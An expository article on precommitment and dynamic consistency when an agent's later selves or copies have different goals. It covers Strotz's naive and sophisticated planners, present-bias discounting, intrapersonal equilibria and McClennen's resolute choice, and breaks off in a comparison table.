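# Precommitment and dynamic consistency when an agent's future selves or copies want different things

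## Selves, copies and what dynamic consistency requires

An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan it judged best at the start is still the plan it judges best at each later point it reaches. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) borrows a shorter definition from the philosopher Edward McClennen: "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". Economists came to the subject by studying saving and procrastination. Philosophers and decision theorists have since extended it to agents whose values change and agents that divide into copies. The difficulty is much the same in all these cases, because one decision-maker draws up the plan and another, who may want something different, has to carry it out.

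The standard illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear the song and live. He stops his crew's ears with wax, tells them to tie him upright to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he frowns and nods at the men to untie him, but two of them get up and tie him tighter. They take out the wax and let him go only when the ship is out of earshot.

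The modern study of the problem began with the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with Ulysses' order to his crew. Strotz asked whether a person who has chosen the best plan for the years ahead will keep to it when free to reconsider. According to Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, earlier writers had noticed that people pay for devices that restrain them, but Strotz was the first theorist to trace the need for such devices to an inconsistency in how people discount delayed rewards.

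A *self* is one of the decision-makers that make up an agent, either the agent at one time or one of its copies. Ulysses before the song and Ulysses during it are two selves. *Precommitment* is an act by one self that makes a later self or copy carry out a chosen plan, by removing or penalizing some of its options or by changing its goals. The rope that ties Ulysses to the mast removes an option, while a savings account with a fee for early withdrawal penalizes one. Changing goals is more unusual, but Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that an agent with access to its own motivations could rewire them.

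### New information and new goals

An agent can drop an intention without being inconsistent. Someone who intends to take a ferry but takes the train after hearing a storm warning has kept to their plan, provided the plan was "take the ferry unless there is a storm". A plan here is a full set of instructions, one for every situation the agent might meet. When the agent learns which situation it is in, it follows the instruction for that situation and has no new reason to change the others.

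A change of goals is a separate case. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) discusses experiences that the philosopher L. A. Paul calls personally transformative. Such an experience changes a person's utility function, the numerical scale on which they rank outcomes, even if it teaches them nothing. Strotz isolated the same kind of change by supposing that all of a planner's expectations come true, including those about their own desires. He argued that the planner will generally still not follow the original plan.

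There is a rough test for telling the two apart. Give the earlier self, in imagination, everything the later self knows, and ask what it would then want done. If it sides with the later self, only information has changed. Ulysses on the approach to the island already knows what the song will do to him, and he wants the ropes to hold anyway. (Had the song carried real news, of a reef ahead, say, the earlier Ulysses would have wanted the crew to act on it, and the wax would have been a mistake. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the reason people do not bind themselves more often.)

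### Why one fixed goal keeps a plan intact

An agent whose goals never change need not worry that new information will disrupt its plan. Suppose it assigns a probability $P(w)$ to each state of the world $w$ and a utility $u$ to each outcome, and ranks plans by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of $u$. Suppose it also updates by conditionalisation, which means that when it learns that an event $E$ has occurred, it sets the probability of each state inside $E$ to $P(w \mid E) = P(w)/P(E)$ and the probability of every other state to zero.

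Let $f$ be the plan it judged best at the start. Let $g$ be a rival plan that matches $f$ unless $E$ occurs, and does something different if it does. Since $f$ was best,

$$\sum_{w \in E} P(w)\,u(f(w)) + \sum_{w \notin E} P(w)\,u(f(w)) \;\ge\; \sum_{w \in E} P(w)\,u(g(w)) + \sum_{w \notin E} P(w)\,u(f(w)).$$

The second sum is the same on both sides, because the plans agree outside $E$, so it cancels. Dividing what remains by $P(E)$, which requires $P(E) > 0$, gives

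$$\sum_{w \in E} P(w \mid E)\,u(f(w)) \;\ge\; \sum_{w \in E} P(w \mid E)\,u(g(w)).$$

This is the comparison the agent will make after it learns $E$, so it will still rank $f$ at least as high as $g$. That last sentence is the step that needs the same utility function throughout. If the later self has a different function $v$, it compares the two plans by the average of $v$, and the first inequality puts no constraint on how that comparison comes out. (The exception is harmless: if $v$ is just $u$ on another scale, multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, the ranking survives.)

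Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, review the standard result for an agent that maximises expected utility with the same utility function before and after a signal. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which here amounts to conditionalisation. Because its goals are fixed, any departure from its plans must come from how it updates.

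The condition $P(E) > 0$ matters because an agent that gives $E$ no chance beforehand gets the same expected utility from every instruction it might write for $E$. Its earlier judgement therefore doesn't favour any instruction over another. *Inertial Updating* (2023) describes the lack of any restriction on beliefs after an event of probability zero as a major drawback of dynamic consistency in the standard model.

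The cancellation in the proof also depends on expected utility, where what happens outside $E$ contributes a separate sum. This separation relies on the independence axiom. Armstrong notes that agents that violate this axiom can change their preferences once part of a gamble has resolved, even if their tastes for the final prizes stay the same. According to Shefrin (2025), when economists speak of changing utility functions, they usually mean either procrastination or this pattern, in which people plan which risks they will accept tomorrow in each contingency, then change their minds as the contingencies play out.

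The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the states are the same whichever plan the agent considers, which fails when there is a good predictor. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz works through an example from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and an empty transparent one. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent must then bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

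Taking both boxes and betting on an error pays $50 more than taking one box and betting on accuracy, whatever the predictor did. The first combination yields $175 rather than $125 in one case, and loses $25 rather than $75 in the other. But after choosing its boxes, an agent that trusts the predictor will bet on accuracy. Schwarz defends a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. On his version, an agent whose desires never change takes one box and bets on accuracy, knowing all along that the other combination would have paid more. Schwarz does not regard this as a defect, because the agent at the first stage controls only that stage and should treat its own later acts as it would treat someone else's.

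So a constant goal does not guarantee dynamic consistency in every conceivable setting. It is enough for an expected-utility maximiser that conditionalises, provided there are no predictors or similar complications. It is harder to say what happens when the later self has a different utility function $u$.

### Goals worded alike that conflict

The simplest case involves no uncertainty. An agent has *present bias* when it gives the present extra weight over all later times. Economists model this by multiplying every future payoff by a factor $\beta$ below 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 1/2, there is no other discounting, and the agent must choose between 100 on day 1 and 150 on day 2.

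| | 100 on day 1 | 150 on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value judged on day 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Value judged on day 1 | 100 | 75 |

On day 0 the agent wants to wait for the 150, but on day 1 it takes the 100, even though nothing has surprised it in the meantime. The day-0 self would lock the money away until day 2 if it could, and would pay up to 50 of the 150 to do so, because it values 100 on day 2 as much as the 100 it expects its day-1 self to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites psychological experiments suggesting that this kind of reversal is real: people and other animals often prefer the larger, later reward from a distance and the smaller one when it is close.

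Discounting does not by itself make plans inconsistent. Strotz distinguished two reasons for weighting a future pleasure differently, its calendar date and its distance from the present. He might care especially about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that weight will be the same in August as in June. Weights that depend on distance do shift as the date approaches, and Strotz proved that they leave plans intact only if they fall at a constant rate, so that a payoff $t$ periods away counts for $k^t$ of its full value. If $k = 0.9$, the two rewards are worth 90 and 121.5 on day 0, and 100 and 135 on day 1. The second is worth 1.35 times the first on both days. With present bias, the same ratio drops from 1.5 on day 0 to 0.75 on day 1.

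It is somewhat odd to call this a change of goals, because the agent could state its rule in the same words on both days, "what I get now counts in full and what I get later counts half". The trouble is that "now" refers to a different day each time. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things, and if those countries go to war, they want opposite things. Replacing "my country" with the name of each country makes the difference explicit.

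An *indexical goal* is stated with "I", "here" or "now", so selves with identically worded goals can rank the same outcomes differently. A *shared goal* ranks states of the world the same way whichever self holds it. A commenter in the online discussion of Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* compares an indexical goal to a file offset stored in a computer's memory, which is a number that marks a position in a file. If the number is copied to a machine with different files, it will point to different data.

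An agent need not be benevolent for its copies to share a goal. Armstrong's first example of an agent whose copies all agree is one obsessed with a single cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips, which it values far above its own life and pleasure or anyone else's. Its copies always agree about what would be best, because "more paperclips" means the same thing for each of them. Agents that count everyone's welfare equally also agree with their copies. A *selfish copy* gives no weight to the welfare of the other copies. Armstrong sums up its attitude as "everything to me!", and such copies disagree because each wants the gains for itself.

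Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, gives a case where this matters for planning. An egoist, who cares only about the experiences it will itself have, is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist prefers the second option. If it thinks it is equally likely to find itself as either copy, the first option is worth 1/2 to it and the second is worth 1. But the copy that chooses is also an egoist, so it takes the 1 unit. The original egoist can foresee this, so it has a reason to turn itself into another kind of agent before it is copied.

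The proof fails here at the same step as in the example of the 100 and the 150. The copy decides as it does because, once it learns which one it is, "pleasure for me" covers only half of what it covered before, not because the original overlooked some detail of the set-up. One could object that learning "I am the copy that chooses" is information, and that the original would also have wanted the 1 unit if told it would be that copy. This is a fair point, and it is part of what makes copies harder than ordinary changes of taste. But the original was never going to be only that copy, since both were going to exist, and it cared about both when it planned.

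### Successive selves and copies

Strotz compared a person's successive selves to separate people, writing that an individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". Successive selves differ from copies that exist at the same time in one respect that bears on everything to do with precommitment, which is that they act in a fixed order. The earlier self acts first and the later self inherits the results, so the earlier self can spend the money, sign the contract or arrange to be physically restrained. The later self can abandon whatever the earlier one left open, but it cannot bind the earlier one.

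Copies have no such order among themselves. They may exist at the same time, in sealed rooms, unable to send messages, and neither can bind the other. The self that existed before the copying is best placed to bind them both, but there may not have been one. Armstrong considers agents that come into existence as copies, with no original to plan on their behalf.

If memory fails, an earlier self also has less power over later ones, and successive selves start to look much like copies. In one of Armstrong's cases, the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, an agent wakes on Monday, goes back to sleep, and wakes on Tuesday with no memory of the first waking. He observes that the Monday self cannot commit the Tuesday self, who will not remember the commitment. This seems right for promises and resolutions but less obvious for money in escrow, which would still be there on Tuesday. Armstrong also doubts that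 the Monday self would clearly give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three, so we can't assume that she cares about her later self.

Exact copies facing the same choice will make the same decision, and if they know this, each can reason about what happens when both choose alike. Successive selves with different tastes lack this advantage. Such reasoning helps copies less in Wei Dai's case, where only one of the two has a choice.

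There are several proposals for what an agent should do when it can see that a later self or a copy will want something else. Strotz proposed that an agent that cannot bind its later selves should predict what they will do and choose the best plan that they will actually carry out, which amounts to looking for an equilibrium among the selves. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and McClennen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, have argued instead that a rational agent will at least sometimes stick to a plan even when its present preferences favour something else. Others would let each self act on its own goals and deny that this is irrational, even if it exposes the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable when offered but together leave the agent with less than it began with. Others would have the agent fix its goals or its policy before the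 selves separate, an approach close to updateless decision theory, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency.

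## Planning around the selves to come

An agent that cannot bind its later selves needs to predict what they will choose. In the example of the 100 and the 150, the day-0 self plans to wait for the larger sum. That plan depends on the day-1 self also waiting, but the day-1 self prefers the 100, so the prediction behind the plan is false. The error can leave the day-0 self worse off by its own standards, because a correct prediction might have led it to act differently on day 0.

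Strotz compared the situation to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each brother cares about all of them but has his own favourites. The eldest divides each year's income, and everyone knows that he will be the next to die and that the next brother will then take over. While he is in charge, he can set up an irrevocable trust, or give extra to his favourites because his successor will not. He would be foolish to draw up a ten-year schedule and assume that his brothers will keep to it.

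### Strotz's types and Pollak's correction

Strotz described three ways of dealing with plans that one's later selves would reject. The spendthrift doesn't see the problem, so each day he makes the plan that seems best that day, follows it for the day, and then makes another. The precommitter sees the problem and restricts his later options. Strotz did this in a small way by taking his salary over twelve months rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used. The thrifty person also sees the problem but can't bind himself, so he settles for the best plan that he will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning.

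Economists now call the spendthrift naive and the thrifty planner sophisticated. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits these terms to Robert Pollak, who in 1968 also found a mistake in Strotz's account of the sophisticated planner. Strotz had concluded that this planner should act as if he discounted the future at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which his true discount function falls at the present moment.

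The problem with Strotz's derivation is that each self only decides how to spread a fixed amount of spending over its own brief period in charge. A real saver also decides how much to leave to later selves, who respond to what they inherit.

A small case shows the difference. Someone has 1 unit of wealth to spend over three days, earns no interest, and gets utility $\ln c$ from spending $c$. The first day's self gives the three days weights of 1, $a$ and $b$. The second day's self gives the two remaining days weights of 1 and $a$, so it will spend a fraction $1/(1+a)$ of whatever it inherits. The first self cannot change that fraction. It therefore chooses $c_1$ to maximise

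$$\ln c_1 + (a+b)\ln(1-c_1) + \text{constant},$$

which gives $c_1 = 1/(1+a+b)$. The answer depends on $b$, the weight on the last day, so it isn't enough to know how steeply the weights fall at the start.

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1/2, this person spends 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A naive person with the same weights would plan to spend 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but would change the plan on the second day and end up spending the same amounts as the first person. Pollak proved that with logarithmic utility the two always save the same share of their wealth.

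Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend his result to utility functions of the form $u(c) = c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$. A higher $\theta$ means that the person is less willing to let spending vary between periods. For any discount function that makes plans inconsistent, the sophisticated saver puts aside a larger share of wealth than the naive one if $\theta$ is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1. (In the last two periods they always agree.)

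One explanation is that foresight has two opposing effects on saving. People who expect their next self to overspend have a reason to leave it less, because the money will do less good. But they also have a reason to leave more, because their later selves will be short of money. So teaching people about their own present bias would not necessarily make them save more. Groneck and colleagues also show that their rule no longer holds once the model includes uncertain wages or limits on borrowing.

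### Solving the game backwards

Most later work uses a simpler discount function. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, trace it to a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Pollak, who were studying how much successive generations would save. David Laibson applied it to a single consumer in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). If $c_t$ is consumption in period $t$ and $T$ is the last period, the self at $t$ maximises

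$$U_t = u(c_t) + \beta\sum_{s=1}^{T-t}\delta^{s}\,u(c_{t+s}), \qquad 0<\beta<1,\quad 0<\delta\le 1.$$

The weights run 1, $\beta\delta$, $\beta\delta^2$ and so on. The weight falls by a factor of $\delta$ from one future period to the next, as in ordinary exponential discounting, but by a factor of $\beta\delta$ from the present to the first future period, where $\beta$ is the present bias.

The selves can then be treated as players in a game. Let $\hat a$ be a strategy, which names an action $\hat a(t,x)$ for each time $t$ and each set of circumstances $x$, such as the amount of money left. Let $J(t,x;a,\hat a)$ be the value that the self at $t$ places on doing $a$ now if all later selves follow $\hat a$. The strategy is an *intrapersonal equilibrium* if

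$$\hat a(t,x) \in \arg\max_a\, J(t,x;a,\hat a) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and } x.$$

No self can then do better in any circumstances by departing from the strategy on its own. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, review the mathematics of such equilibria and note that the definition needs more care in continuous time, because changing an action at a single instant has no effect. The usual remedy is to let each self control a short interval of length $\epsilon$ and require that its gain from deviating, divided by $\epsilon$, has no positive limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. A gain that shrinks faster than $\epsilon$ passes this test, so the selves may still have a small incentive to deviate.

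When there is a last period, one can find the equilibrium by working backward from it. In the example of 100 on day 1 or 150 on day 2, where $\beta$ is 1/2 and $\delta$ is 1, the day-1 self will take the 100. The day-0 self expects this and values that outcome at 50, but it would value a guaranteed 150 at 75. It would therefore pay up to 25 on day 0 for an irrevocable bond that pays out the 150 on day 2. The bond has to be irrevocable because the day-1 self would cash it in for anything above 75. A naive day-0 self would pay nothing for the bond, since it expects to wait anyway.

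Sophistication can also make an agent less patient. Suppose the agent can also take 60 on day 0 and give up the later sums. A naive day-0 self expects to wait until day 2, which it values at 75, so it turns down the 60, but its day-1 self then takes the 100. A sophisticated day-0 self foresees this and values the 100 at only 50, so it takes the 60. He and Zhou cite a similar result by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999), in which sophisticated agents with present bias collect an immediate reward too early and end up with lower long-run utility than naive ones.

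It is debatable whether the sophisticated agent did worse here. Its day-0 self prefers 60 now to 100 tomorrow, so by that self's standards it did better. Someone who weighted all days equally would say it wasted 40. The researchers He and Zhou doubt that there is a common standard for ranking the types.

Naive agents may also become sophisticated by watching themselves. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, consider a naive agent that repeatedly faces the same problem, choosing in each period whether to stop or continue. After each round it plans again, assuming its later selves will do what they did last time. Each round corrects at least one more step, starting from the end, so an agent with $T$ periods reaches the sophisticated strategy after at most $T-1$ rounds. The naive agent that passed up the 60 needs only one round, because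 once it has seen itself take the 100 on day 1, it takes the 60 next time.

Whether real people are this foresighted is an empirical question, and Tyson complains that economists mostly assumed they are. Laibson described the game between selves as standard practice, but Tyson points out that the theoretical papers Laibson cited had never examined whether sophistication suited any particular application. Laibson did argue that people hold houses, pensions and other illiquid assets partly to restrain their own spending. Tyson replies that employers and governments may have designed many retirement plans to steer people who lacked this foresight.

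### An example where every self would like the others to work

In the examples so far, the selves disagree about a single choice, but they can also face a problem more like that of a group whose members each want the others to contribute.

Suppose that on each of ten days the agent can work or shirk. Work costs 1 that day and returns 1.6 the next, again with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$. Each self values its own work at $-1 + 0.8 = -0.2$, so it shirks unless its choice affects what later selves do. It values each later self's work at $\tfrac12(-1+1.6) = 0.3$, since both the cost and the return lie in its future. If $k$ selves come after it, it values work by itself and all of them at $-0.2 + 0.3k$, which is 2.5 for the first self. This value is positive whenever $k \ge 1$, so every self but the last would rather that it and all later selves work than that none of them do.

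All ten selves shirk. The tenth has no successor to influence, so it shirks whatever the others have done. The ninth knows that the tenth will shirk regardless, so working would give it only the $-0.2$, and it shirks too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier self, back to the first. The result would be the same over a thousand days, as long as every self knows which day is the last.

Without a known last day, the selves can do better. Let there be a probability $q$, after each day, that the agent will face the choice again, and suppose that each self works if all earlier selves have worked and shirks otherwise. A self that works keeps the others working, which it values at

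$$-0.2 + 0.3\,(q + q^2 + \cdots) = -0.2 + 0.3\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A self that shirks gets 0, because every later self shirks as well. Working is at least as good if $q$ is 0.4 or more. The threat is also credible in equilibrium, because after a lapse each self expects the rest to shirk, and its best response is to shirk too.

Stronger present bias makes this harder. With $\beta = 0.4$, a self values its own work at $-0.36$ and a successor's at 0.24, so $q$ has to be at least 0.6. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, finds something similar for governments that are tempted to break their promises of low inflation but fear for their reputations. In her model, present bias in the policymaker narrows the range of inflation targets that reputation can enforce.

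However, the arrangement has a weakness, because after a lapse the next self would be better off if everyone forgot about it and started again. If the selves will always forgive a lapse, today's self can shirk and count on the others to work from tomorrow, which it prefers to working today. Strotz noticed that sentences beginning "I resolve, starting next ..." are familiar. Groups have the same difficulty when they threaten to punish a member and then find that they would all gain by not doing so. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if it doesn't depend on such threats. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that an adequate theory of consistent planning needs a stricter test than the standard equilibrium condition, and uses one concept for both the individual and the group problem.

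Without a last day, the effort example has at least two equilibria, one in which every self works and one in which none do. An agent cannot use backward induction to choose between them, because there is no last day to reason back from. To predict its later selves, it needs some other reason to expect one equilibrium, such as its own record so far.

### Hammond's potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond objected to sophisticated choice in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). His example is a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Beforehand, the person would most like to try it and then stop. His second choice is to abstain, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to keep taking it. A naive person takes the drug intending to stop and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person sees that he wouldn't stop, so he abstains.

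This looks sensible, and it is the best he can do if he has no way to bind himself. Hammond objects that the person's choice between two options depends on a third that he never takes. If the drug were impossible to obtain a second time, he would try it once rather than abstain. When he has the option to continue, he abstains instead. In the usual theory of choice, someone with a stable ranking of outcomes never reverses his choice in this way.

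One can reply that addiction is a relevant option here, because the potential addict would choose it if he ever got that far. Its presence means he can no longer bring about "try it and stop". Gul and Pesendorfer make this reply precise. They show that when each later choice maximises some objective, Strotz's sophisticated agent is distinguished by its indifference to the removal of an option from a later set of choices if the self who faces that set would not have chosen it. The potential addict meets this condition, because he is sensitive only to the removal of an option that his later self would take.

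The reply shows that he is predicting correctly, but it doesn't fully answer Hammond's point. If the person could make a binding choice among the three outcomes before trying the drug, he would choose to try it and stop. If he has to choose in two stages, he abstains. The possible outcomes and his initial ranking of them are the same in both cases, yet he acts differently. Hammond thought that a rational agent's choices should depend only on the consequences available. A defender of consistent planning has to reject this and say that the sequence of decisions matters because it determines which self makes each choice.

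### Where the theory gives no answer

Sometimes there is no best plan, because a later self is indifferent between two options and the earlier self is not. Suppose the day-0 self can attach a fee $p$ to taking the 100 early, which costs the day-0 self a tenth of $p$. The day-1 self then compares $100 - p$ from taking the money early with 75 from waiting. If it waits when the two are equal, the best fee is exactly 25. If it takes the money when they are equal, there is no best fee, because any fee above 25 works and a smaller one, still above 25, always costs less.

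The natural fix is to assume that an indifferent self does what the earlier self would like. This may not be enough with a longer chain of selves, because two earlier selves may want the tie broken differently. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari gave an example in 1973 in which no consistent plan exists, and Gul and Pesendorfer prove a general result for when consumption can be any number between 0 and 1. They assume that, whatever the agent has consumed so far, there are two nearly identical futures, one that it would commit to and another that it would choose if left free. The beta-delta model cannot accommodate such an agent beyond three periods. The difficulty does not arise if there are only finitely many levels of consumption.

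How much this matters depends on what one wants from the theory. In a simple savings problem with a fixed horizon and the power utility functions above, Groneck and colleagues find exactly one equilibrium for any positive discount weights. Gul and Pesendorfer want a theory that can rank every possible set of later options, including some very awkward ones. For those cases they offer a substitute, a model in which the agent has stable preferences but resisting temptation lowers its utility. This model always has a solution, and it can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory.

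### What an observer can learn from choices

That last result also means that an observer may be unable to detect a conflict between selves from a person's behaviour. Observers usually see what people do but seldom what they had planned, and an abandoned plan may leave no trace. The person with logarithmic utility is an extreme case, because an agent with stable goals would also spend 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 if it gave the three days fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The shares are the same at any level of wealth, so more data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* is about cases like this, where preferences change but the resulting choices could have come from a single fixed utility function.

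Tests that look only at realised spending can also be too lenient. Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford (2021) proposed testing the sophisticated beta-delta model by checking whether a consumer's spending satisfies its first-order conditions, the equations that hold at a smooth optimum. This kind of test is exact for a consumer with exponential discounting. For the beta-delta consumer, however, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) prove in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that some data satisfy the equations although no equilibrium of the model could have produced them. They also find exact tests for naive and for sophisticated choice in a more general model, but these require several observations of the same person choosing from different sets of options, which are easier to collect in a laboratory than in a survey.

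Choices between sets of options are more revealing. Suppose that someone on day 0 would rather be left with only the 150 than have a choice between the 150 and the 100, and regards having that choice as no better than being left with only the 100. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that these preferences show the person expects to take the 100 if given the choice. A researcher has to watch the later choice to find out whether that expectation is right. The preferences also don't settle whether the day-1 self is better off with the 100. On Strotz's account it is, and the bond benefits the day-0 self at the day-1 self's expense. If the 100 is instead a temptation that takes too much self-control to resist, the agent is better off on both days without it.

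### A plan that the agent will follow

Consistent planning gives the agent a plan that no later self will have reason to abandon, provided that an equilibrium exists and the selves expect the same one. The plan may not be one that any self would have chosen if it could dictate to the others. When the 60 was available on day 0, the day-0 self most preferred the 150 and the day-1 self most preferred the 100, but the agent ended up with the 60.

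All the selves would have done better with the 150 on day 2. It would have been worth 75 to the day-0 self, which got only 60, and 75 and 150 to its successors, which got nothing. The ten selves who shirked would also have done better if they had all worked. Even the tenth would have gained 1.6 from the ninth's work and lost only 0.2 on its own. In both cases, the selves lost out because each correctly predicted that the next would not cooperate.

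## Standing by a plan after one's goals change

Those predictions were correct because each self would consider only what it could still gain. The philosopher Edward McClennen denied that a rational agent must choose this way. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he argued that having adopted a plan can be a reason to carry it out, even without a rope, bond or fine to enforce it. A *resolute* agent makes its later choices fit its plan, whereas a sophisticated agent adjusts its plan to fit what its later selves will do.

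In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) explains that a resolute agent sticks to its plan only if events turn out as it expected. Someone who planned to take the ferry can still switch to the train after hearing a storm warning. McClennen also leaves aside people who lose control of their will altogether. If the Sirens' song works on Ulysses like a physically addictive drug, he has to be tied up. McClennen is interested in a Ulysses who can still think clearly but ranks the outcomes differently once he hears the song, and decides afresh from the new ranking.

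### What it costs to decide afresh

The argument starts from the sophisticated agent's belief that it cannot carry out the plan to wait for the 150. Caring about outcomes doesn't by itself rule out the plan, because the agent ranks the outcomes one way on day 0 and the other way on day 1. The plan is ruled out only if the agent also accepts a principle that McClennen calls separability, which requires it to choose at each point as it would if it faced the remaining options with no earlier plan. An agent with a present bias of 1/2 that first met the choice on day 1 would take the 100, so separability rules out waiting.

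McClennen then considers the drawbacks of this principle. Suppose a bank offers the day-0 self an irrevocable bond that pays 140 on day 2, with the bank keeping the other 10 of the 150 as a fee. The sophisticated agent buys it, because on day 0 it values the 140 at 70 and the 100 it would otherwise take at only 50. If it had waited, it would have received 150, which both selves would have preferred, since on either day 150 on day 2 is worth 75 and 140 is worth 70. Binding oneself also reduces freedom and flexibility. For example, a man tied to a mast can do little if his crew mutinies.

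These losses count against sophisticated choice because the agent could avoid them. Only its own habit of deciding afresh keeps it from getting the full 150. Decision theorists already assume that a naive agent will change its ways once it understands what it loses by being naive, and McClennen thinks a sophisticated agent should become resolute for the same reason. Anyone who insists on separability has to accept that a fully rational agent will do worse, by its own standards, than one with a convenient kind of irrationality.

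One defence of separability is that a person's choice must come from the preferences they have when they choose, since a past preference can't directly affect a later choice. McClennen replies that this doesn't settle much, because someone may now prefer to do what they earlier decided to do. But he doesn't want his case to depend on people who happen to like keeping to plans, so he appeals to what the selves gain by coordinating, as a reason that would persuade even people who don't.

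McClennen therefore defends only resoluteness that works as cooperation, where each self does better than it would if the selves could not coordinate. He does not defend the resoluteness of an agent whose early self has learned to tyrannise over the later ones. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) draws a similar contrast between treating one's other selves as things "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", in the philosopher P. F. Strawson's phrase, and reasoning with them as partners.

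### Promises, regret and resolutions

David Gauthier reached a similar view by thinking about assurances between people. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts David Hume's story about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida. Once his crops are in, he'll have nothing to gain from returning the help. His neighbour knows this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone.

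Gauthier thinks the first farmer has misunderstood what his aims give him reason to do. The farmer should judge a way of deliberating by how well his life goes if he uses it, including the opportunities it opens up. If he is someone who returns help, he can sincerely promise to do so, and he gets his neighbour's help. On this view, an agent deciding whether to honour a commitment should ask, when the time comes, whether honouring it will leave them better off than if they had made no commitment.

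The commitment need not have been the best one available. Someone who offers $100 for an object should pay even after learning that the seller would have taken $50, provided the object was worth the price. But someone who carelessly promised to attend a minor meeting, forgetting that they needed the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise. A single threat normally does not pass the test, because carrying it out after it has failed leaves the agent worse off than never having made it. Gauthier allows that a general policy of making threats might pass if its benefits outweigh the harm to the agent from carrying some of them out.

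Michael Bratman gives more weight to how people will later see their choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a rational planner is under some pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and normally avoids changes they will regret when the plan is over. For example, someone who means to save for retirement may prefer to spend each month's contribution when the time comes. They can foresee that giving in every time will leave them with a retirement they find unacceptable. Bratman doesn't treat regret as decisive, since people sometimes regret things for bad reasons.

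Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), emphasizes whether the person reconsiders the plan at all. For him, a resolution is an intention that someone forms to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so that by evening a second drink seems like a good idea. Someone who reconsiders then will probably decide to have it. Holton argues that it can be rational not to reconsider, if a habit of not reconsidering such resolutions serves the person well.

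When a later self does stop to reconsider, McClennen would have it ask whether the plan benefits all the selves. Gauthier would have it compare its position with the one it would be in if it had made no commitment, and Bratman would have it ask how it will feel afterwards. Holton's defence mainly covers people who haven't reconsidered, and is less help to those who have.

### When the later self gains, and when it loses

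In the effort example, every self except the last gains if it and its successors all keep to a plan of working. Andreou describes an everyday version in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022). Each of a person's selves wants a comfortable retirement but would like the others to do the saving.

A self is still tempted to cheat, because it saves 0.2 by shirking while the others work. McClennen's argument against free riders in groups applies here. If it is rational for some members to shirk and for others to work, something must distinguish them, since they can't all be the exception. The early selves in the effort example are all in much the same position, so it is hard to see why any of them should be exempt.

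The tenth self differs from the others because it has no successor. If it considers only what will follow from its work, it will shirk, and the plan will unravel backward from the last self, as it did for the sophisticated agent. Gauthier's test avoids this by counting what the tenth self has already received, since, like the farmer whose crops are already in, it has had its benefit before its turn to work. With no plan it would have got nothing. Under the plan it gets 1.6 from the ninth self's work and gives up 0.2 by working, so it comes out 1.4 ahead.

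People might also keep working for a reason unrelated to resoluteness. Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* explains willpower as a bargain among successive selves who treat their situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If today's choice affects what a person expects of themselves tomorrow, even a sophisticated agent may have reason to work. But the tenth self has no such reason if it knows it is the last.

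The choice between the 100 and the 150 is harder because the answer depends on what the day-0 self would do if it did not trust its successor. The table compares three versions, and in all of them waiting for the 150 is worth 75 to each self.

| What the day-0 self does if it expects the day-1 self to give in | Worth to the day-0 self | Worth to the day-1 self |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the day-1 self takes the 100 | 50 | 100 |
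| Buys the bond that pays 140 on day 2 | 70 | 70 |
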